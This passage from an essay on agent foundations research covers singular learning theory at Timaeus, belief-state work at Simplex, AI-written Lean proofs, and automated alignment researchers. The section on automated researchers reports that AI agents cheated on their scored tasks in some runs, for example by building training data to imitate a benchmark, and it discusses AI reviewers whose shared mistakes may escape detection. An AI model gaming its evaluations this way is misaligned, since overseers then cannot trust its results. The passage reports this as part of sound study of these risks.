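Some mathematicians have tried to connect theory to trained networks instead. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. Its central quantity is the *learning coefficient*, λ. Let w* be a network's trained weights and L(w) the loss at weights w. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above L(w*). When ε is small,

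V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant. (Some cases need an extra logarithmic factor.)

For example, if a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², then w₂ can take any value, and the weights with loss below ε form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. A lower λ means that the weights need less precise tuning, and in that sense the solution is simpler.

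Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner with n examples approximately favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n.

Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ 50 higher. The learner favours the simple solution until 0.01n exceeds 50 log n, at about 55,000 examples, and then switches. The theory therefore predicts that learning happens in stages, as more accurate but more complicated solutions replace simple ones.

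In 2024 Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and colleagues looked for such stages in a small two-layer transformer. They saved the model at many points while it trained on text, and estimated λ at each point by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the loss rose. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then checked what the model had learned in each stage. It first learned which words commonly follow each other, then longer phrases. It then formed the attention heads that induction heads depend on, and finally the induction heads.

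That is a good result for a quantity defined for purely mathematical reasons. But the model was tiny, and the formula describes a Bayesian learner, while networks learn by gradient descent. Nobody has proved that the two behave alike. The experiment also shows only that changes in λ coincide with changes in the model. Developers would need to know whether a particular change in λ means that a model has become dangerous, and they can't yet determine that from the theory.

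### Computational mechanics at Simplex

Simplex uses computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how to predict random processes. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Filan (2024) interviewed Simplex's two founders about applying computational mechanics to neural networks.

The central quantity is the *belief state*. If a source of letters has internal states that an observer can't see, the belief state is the set of probabilities that a perfect predictor would give those states after seeing the letters so far.

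One source that Shai, Riechers and colleagues studied has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 90%, or moves to each of the others with probability 5%. It then produces a letter, which matches its current state 85% of the time and is each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
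|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

Each row corresponds to a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales.

Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter. The letters were its only information about the hidden states. They then fitted a linear probe from the transformer's activations to the correct beliefs, and the probe's outputs traced the same fractal as those beliefs.

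Earlier research showed that a probe can find information a network never uses, which is a reason for caution. But the fractal was absent before training. With another source, the activations also distinguished belief states that led to the same prediction for the next letter but different predictions for later ones. The network therefore represented more about the source than it needed to predict the next letter, as the theory predicts for a good predictor.

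### Whether this is still agent foundations

Both experiments tested a mathematical definition against a real network, which researchers in agent foundations have rarely done. Simplex's work comes close to one of the field's problems, because a belief state is a precise account of what a predictor needs to know about its world. But the transformer was much larger than the three-state source of its training data, while Emmy, the agent who is part of her own world, has to model something larger than herself. The transformer also made no choices, so the experiment has no bearing on the five-and-ten problem. Timaeus studies how networks learn, which is further from the question of what an agent is.

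Timaeus and Simplex brought people and methods into alignment from outside, and they don't seem to have grown by drawing people out of agent foundations. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics, and Simplex's founders came from physics and neuroscience. Both groups appear under interpretability in the staff list, but their leaders didn't come from another alignment field.

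The methods may matter more than the networks. Gietelink Oldenziel, an organiser of Iliad, points out that Timaeus and Simplex both rely on existing mathematical frameworks, Timaeus on Watanabe's and Simplex on the physicist James Crutchfield's. Both groups could therefore start with definitions that others had already worked out. Complexity theory and cryptography also grew after researchers agreed on definitions. This pattern is less encouraging for decision theory, because organisers can borrow a framework only if a suitable one exists.

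The new work could still draw people away from agent foundations in future. A mathematician who takes Iliad's course can choose between a theory with experiments and one without, and most would reasonably choose the one with experiments. Agent foundations would gain most from an experiment for which two definitions of an agent predict different results. The world-model theorem comes closest to providing one, since it predicts what a capable agent must have learned, but nobody seems to have used a trained network to choose between rival definitions.

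### What cheap proofs would change

AI systems are changing how much work a proof takes. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it hadn't made public. Many included proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

In early 2025, Altair asked contractors about writing Lean proofs of two theorems relevant to agent foundations. Many were interested, but he concluded that the cost would far exceed the benefit. If AI systems can now write such proofs cheaply, a theorist without an expert colleague could check whether a proof is correct.

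Proofs can also help test a definition. Suppose a theorist takes one month to think of a new definition of rational choice and five months to work out what it implies for the five-and-ten problem and other standard cases. She can test two definitions a year. If an AI system reduces the five months to a week, she can test nine or ten. Most will fail, but she will have spent about five weeks on each instead of six months.

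Lean can check whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but not whether a definition is the right one. Founders of Resolution, who are betting heavily on AI mathematicians, think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They believe people learn this judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship, and that current AI systems have less of it than the best researchers. They hope to collect examples of expert judgement and train models on them, but nobody knows how well that will work.

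Making proofs easier to produce could even worsen the shortage of mentors. An experienced theorist who took one day per manuscript to decide whether it mattered would need about three working years to get through 722 of them.

### Automated researchers and scored tasks

AI agents have already done well at alignment research whose results can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to reduce, such as deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent kept trying to improve the score for up to 48 hours.

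The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method that failed completely on one benchmark couldn't do well overall.

For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a person.

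Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Still, starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that the agents needed little guidance on these tasks.

The agents depended heavily on the scoring, however. When they had only one benchmark to improve on, their gains didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because good benchmarks already existed, and they mention ELK as an example of research that is much harder to supervise. They caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by building training data to imitate a benchmark. An agent asked to find the right definition of agency would have no benchmark to improve on, and nobody could easily tell whether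 it had cheated.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why unscored work is risky to automate. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy* ones, where experts can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If people train AI systems to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

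Extra AI reviewers may not help much. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of approving a bad definition. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five approve it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the reviewers are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 1 in 5. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be more correlated than people's, because the systems share training data and often weights.

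Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the paper's four authors, helped found Resolution anyway. They don't seem to have changed their minds about the danger, since Resolution cites the paper and says it isn't confident that automation will work in time. It hopes that theory and experiments together will catch errors that either would miss alone. This approach is reasonable for theories that make predictions about networks, but it offers less protection for definitions that nobody can test.

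Automation will probably widen the gap between interpretability and agent foundations at first. Many interpretability projects already have proxy tasks with scores, so researchers can give them to AI agents. Automation will also produce more theorems in agent foundations, but only a few people can judge which ones matter. The evidence for this prediction is indirect, since Chen and colleagues automated safety training, not interpretability. The prediction would be wrong if AI systems became good at judging definitions, since that would end the field's main shortage.

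### What can be built, and at what cost

The four conditions differ in how much organisers can supply without an AI system to experiment on.

| Condition | What organisers can build, and how | Cost to the original question | What needs an existing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Quick checks on proofs, using Lean and AI systems; a public set of cases that any definition should handle | Researchers may design definitions to pass the listed cases | Evidence that a definition describes real AI |
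| Separable problems | Conjectures with shared definitions, borrowed from mature theories where possible | Problems that don't fit the shared definitions may be neglected | Testing whether separate results fit together in a real network |
| Legibility | A journal with paid expert reviewers; theorems in terms that other fields know | Researchers may drift towards publishable questions | Benchmark scores and demand from AI companies |
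| Mentorship capacity | Courses, solved exercises, a history of failed definitions and paid fellowships | Students may treat provisional definitions as settled | Experiments that correct newcomers without a mentor's help |

Organisers have made the most progress on legibility and the early stages of training, which money can buy fairly directly. They have done much less to provide feedback on definitions, although part of the solution would cost little money. A small group could collect 30 standard cases like the five-and-ten problem, state what a good definition should imply in each, and record which existing definitions pass. Iliad's organisers have said they would welcome a paper that collects and compares definitions of an agent. With such a collection, a newcomer could find out within days that an idea has a known flaw, which at present she may learn only from a senior theorist.

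Experts disagree about some of the cases in the collection, and a definition could pass all 30 and still be wrong about real systems. ARC's contest has also shown how quickly people find ways to exploit a score. The collection would therefore be more useful for rejecting definitions than for ranking them, and its editors should probably keep adding cases.

Shared definitions are harder to supply, because organisers can put theorists in the same building and pay them to compare ideas but can't make them agree. Organisers also shouldn't push too hard for agreement, because settling on a bad definition for the sake of growth would make the field's original question harder to answer.

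### Whether the field should stay small

Some people may conclude that agent foundations is better off small. Its main task is to find the right concepts, and two or three people who know each other's thinking well may do this better than fifty who don't. Logical induction came from a small group, and Kenna and Berche's figures for pure mathematics suggest that two or three people can be enough. New members also take up time. Dovetail's fellows needed three months to learn the background, and Altair struggled to follow just four projects.

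Growth could also change who joins. Altair noticed that his applicants fell into two groups: people already committed to agent foundations, and people who seemed to be applying for anything related to AI. A field with far more money would attract more of the second group, and they would have good reason to choose problems that lead quickly to papers. If the field then grew as string theory did, without testing its ideas against the world, the outcome could be worse than staying small, because developers might rely on an impressive theory that turned out to be wrong.

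But staying small has already hurt the field badly, because so much of it depended on MIRI. Altair also reported that the quality of his applicants kept astonishing him and that he wished he had more money to offer them, so a lack of good candidates doesn't seem to be what keeps the field small.

Having more groups would also help scientifically, because separate groups could arrive at equivalent definitions independently, as happened with computable functions. Agreement within one close team is much weaker evidence that a definition is right, because its members influence each other.

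These arguments favour several small groups over one large one. Five groups of four would employ 20 people, compared with the eight on the staff list. At CORAL's cost of about $200,000 per researcher, they would need around $4 million a year, a small fraction of Resolution's grant. Each group would need at least one person who can tell a promising definition from a bad one, and the field may not have five such people free to lead a group. If it doesn't, funders could start with two or three groups and spend the rest of the money on training.
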